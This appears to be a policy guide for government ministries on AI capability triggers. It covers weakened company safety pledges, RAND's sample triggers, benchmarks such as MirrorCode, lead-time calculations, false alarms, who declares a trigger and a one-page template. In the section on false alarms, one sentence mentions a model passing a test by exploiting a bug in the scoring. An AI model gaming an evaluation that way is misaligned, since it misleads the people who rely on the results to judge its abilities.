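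In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The primer had suggested that companies include an "escape clause" for a similar case, in which a rival without such a commitment was close to building a more capable model. Stating the exception at the start weakens the promise but lets outsiders know how much they can rely on it.

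On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The release did not necessarily break the original rule, which applied to the risk remaining after mitigations, and OpenAI had revised its framework by then. Still, an official who had read the early framework and expected "critical" to mean a halt would have planned for the wrong outcome.

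OpenAI's threshold led the company to restrict who could use the most dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic abandoned the part of its commitment that would have required the greatest sacrifice. Two cases can't show that commitments always weaken, but they support the primer's warning that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

Governments can go back on their promises too. A ministry can make this harder by publishing the trigger, setting aside the money and, for the most important responses, writing them into law. It should also avoid promising a response so expensive that ministers would probably abandon it when the trigger was met.

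### RAND's two sample triggers in 2026

Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise the assumption that AGI is far off if, for example, AI can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects" or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. By late 2026, whether either event had happened depended on how an official read the wording.

**Multiweek software projects.** The best evidence of AI working alone comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR. A model has to rebuild an entire program without its source code or internet access, and the copy has to produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked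 for 19 days without human intervention.

The original programs are open source, so models may have seen them in training. Epoch AI found that models also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, but it cannot rule out that memory helped. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex tasks. The tasks are also easier to define than most software projects, because the original program determines what the new one should do.

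The rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, was a real project on a much larger scale, but AI did not do it alone. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once to translate 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before he merged it, but it introduced 19 known faults, which his team later fixed.

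Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude before it wrote any code. For most of the 11 days, he read the output and had Claude change its procedure when something went wrong. About two minutes into one early run, the copies of Claude began interfering with one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a large budget. The Bun rewrite cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in Claude's reputation, but outsiders can inspect the code.

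A labour ministry might still find the Bun rewrite more informative than MirrorCode, because one supervisor who can do the work of three engineers could affect employment even if AI never works alone. But the rewrite is not evidence of lost jobs, because Sumner says his team would not have attempted it without AI.

On a generous reading, the software trigger fired on 10 April 2026, when *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported evidence that AI could already do "some weeks-long coding tasks". That was seven weeks after the date of the benchmark scores in the RAND review. On a strict reading, which requires ordinary projects and no supervision, neither case is enough. The generous reading is more sensible here because RAND's response is only to revise an assumption. A ministry that ties an action to the trigger would need to state the kind of project, the success rate and how much human help it allows.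 It could use the MirrorCode leaderboard, for which Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each, and require a model to solve two-thirds of them.

**Automated AI research.** Anthropic's own ratings place the company far below 50% if "substantially automated" means that AI leads the work (26% in August 2026), and far above 50% if it's enough for AI to collaborate (more than 90% by November). Both figures cover only Anthropic, whereas RAND's trigger refers to AI research in general.

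Karnofsky proposes a tripwire that avoids some of this ambiguity. It is met if AI can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar total cost, or if AI progress becomes dramatically faster than it was from 2022 to 2024, whatever the cause. The speed of progress matters more to a planner than who led each project. A ministry would still have to choose a number for "dramatically". If it chose double, METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate would be just below the threshold. However, the estimate's confidence interval extends to 2.8, and the earlier rate is not the one Karnofsky uses.

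### How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger has to fire while there is still time to prepare. Suppose a measure must be ready when AI has a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, and takes 18 months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it will double *L*/*d* times during a lead time of *L* months, so the ministry has to start when the horizon reaches

trigger level = threshold / 2^(*L*/*d*).

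METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months. Kokotajlo's more recent estimate is four months. These give

167 / 2^(18/7) = 28 hours, and

167 / 2^(18/4) = 7.4 hours.

AI had passed the 7.4-hour level by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 28-hour level is in that range. METR added longer tasks in November, so a ministry that wants to use 28 hours as a trigger should first check whether METR can now measure it reliably.

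A ministry that started the 18-month measure in December 2026 would finish in June 2028. If AI time horizons doubled every four months from the 12-hour figure, they would reach 167 hours in about May 2027, and the measure would be about a year late. If they doubled every seven months, they would reach 167 hours in about May 2028, and the measure would be about a month late.

The table gives trigger levels for other lead times, with the same 167-hour threshold.

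| Lead time | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92 hours | 59 hours |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 21 hours |
| 18 months | 28 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 36 months | 4.7 hours | 20 minutes |

AI passed both trigger levels for the three-year measure before 2026, so the ministry can no longer wait for a trigger and has to decide from a forecast. Shortening the lead time helps much more than refining the trigger. If advance contracts with colleges cut the lead time from 18 months to six, the trigger level on the faster trend would rise from 7.4 hours to 59. That is well above the 11.3 hours measured for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under METR's standard scoring rule, so the ministry would have time to wait.

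The lead time must include every delay between the event and the finished measure. If publishing a measurement takes three months and a review takes another three, the 18-month measure really has a lead time of 24 months, and its trigger levels fall to 15.5 and 2.6 hours.

Measurement errors also matter, and they affect triggers much more than long-term predictions. METR's original paper argues that its long-term prediction would hold even if the measured horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. But a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so if horizons doubled every seven months, a trigger would fire almost two years too early or too late. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for the bioinformatics toolkit covers about three doublings, so a trigger based on such estimates could have the same problem.

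### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fire when nothing important has changed, because a model may pass a test by memorising similar tasks or exploiting a bug in the scoring. It can also fail to fire when it should, because testers may not know how to get the best performance from a model, or a company may keep its strongest system private. METR has left some models out of its tracker, so a trigger that depended on the tracker could miss a model that should have set it off.

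Using two indicators can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The indicator in the expected-cost example gives a warning in 70% of cases where AI progress is fast and 20% of cases where it is slow. This example adds a second, independent indicator with the same rates and assumes a forecast with a 20% chance of fast progress.

| Rule | Warns if progress is fast | Warns if progress is slow | Chance of fast progress after a warning |
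|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Either of two | 91% | 36% | 39% |
| Both | 49% | 4% | 75% |

A ministry should therefore start a review when either indicator gives a warning, because missing fast progress does more harm than an unnecessary review. For an expensive action, it can require warnings from both. But requiring both misses about half of the fast cases, so this rule is unsuitable where a delay would be disastrous. The benefit of using two indicators is also smaller than the table shows if both are wrong for the same reasons. This could happen with METR's time horizon and MirrorCode, because both mainly measure software skills and METR worked on both.

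The response to a test result should also match the test's difficulty. Karnofsky notes that most tests of dangerous capabilities, such as answering questions about biology, are much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. A pass should therefore start a review and preparations for what Karnofsky calls a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, this could mean having a model guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty.

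If a model passes the limit eval, no remaining practical test could show that it is safe. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume the dangerous capability may well be present and act accordingly. A limit eval takes time to organise, so a ministry that waited for the result before preparing might be too late. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends building in a buffer by making protections mandatory when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near.

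A fixed review date protects against triggers that fail to go off. If the ministry reviews its plan every six months whatever the indicators show, a benchmark that has stopped working can delay the discovery of a problem by at most six months.

### Who declares that a trigger has fired

Someone has to decide whether a new result meets the definition. A company should not decide this about its own model, because it would lose money if the answer were yes. The official who has to pay for the response should not decide either, because they would have a reason to doubt the evidence, and nor should an agency whose budget would grow, because it would have a reason to accept it. A chief scientific adviser or a national statistician is a better choice, if they can consult people who know how to test AI.

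The Federation of American Scientists suggests a government-wide hub, which could draw on evidence from several departments and declare that a security trigger had been met. A ministry can name an official to watch its own triggers without waiting for such a hub.

The official should have a deadline, such as ten working days after a result appears, and should publish the reasons for either answer. If the official misses the deadline, the review should start automatically. This addresses RAND's worry that people will dispute what a threshold means when a result appears, because an unresolved dispute can't delay the review past the deadline. Officials can discuss what the result means during the review.

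For security triggers, which depend on evidence about unreleased models, the Federation of American Scientists recommends trusted arrangements for developers to share information with the government. An official could then announce that a trigger had been met without publishing details of a dangerous capability.

### A one-page template

The template below puts RAND's research trigger into a form that an official could use. The example is a review trigger, so a figure from a company is acceptable as a starting point. The 60% threshold, the deadlines and the dates are illustrative.

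| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | The exact quantity, its publisher and the version of the test | Share of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided, as OpenAI defined it in October 2026 |
| **Level** | The value that fires the trigger, with the calculation behind it | 50%. The ministry wants to finish its review before the share reaches 60%. The share rose by about 3.3 points a month from March to October, and the review takes three months, so 60 − (3 × 3.3) ≈ 50 |
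| **Owner** | The person who declares that the trigger has fired, a deputy and a deadline | The chief scientific adviser, or the deputy adviser, within ten working days of publication. If neither decides, the review starts |
| **Response** | What starts, who does it and what money is available | A strategy team of three reconsiders every plan that assumes AGI will come after 2035 and reports within three months. No new programme starts automatically |
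| **Review date** | When officials will check the trigger even if it has not fired | 1 June 2027 |
| **Expiry** | When the trigger lapses unless somebody renews it, and what would end it sooner | 31 December 2027, or earlier if OpenAI changes the tasks or stops publishing. Either change starts a review |

The trigger level is calculated by subtraction because the share has been rising by a roughly estimated number of points a month. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, the ministry should use the time-horizon formula. OpenAI's agents had reached 46% in October, so at the recent rate this trigger would fire on data from late November or December 2026. The ministry should choose the three members of the strategy team before it publishes the page.
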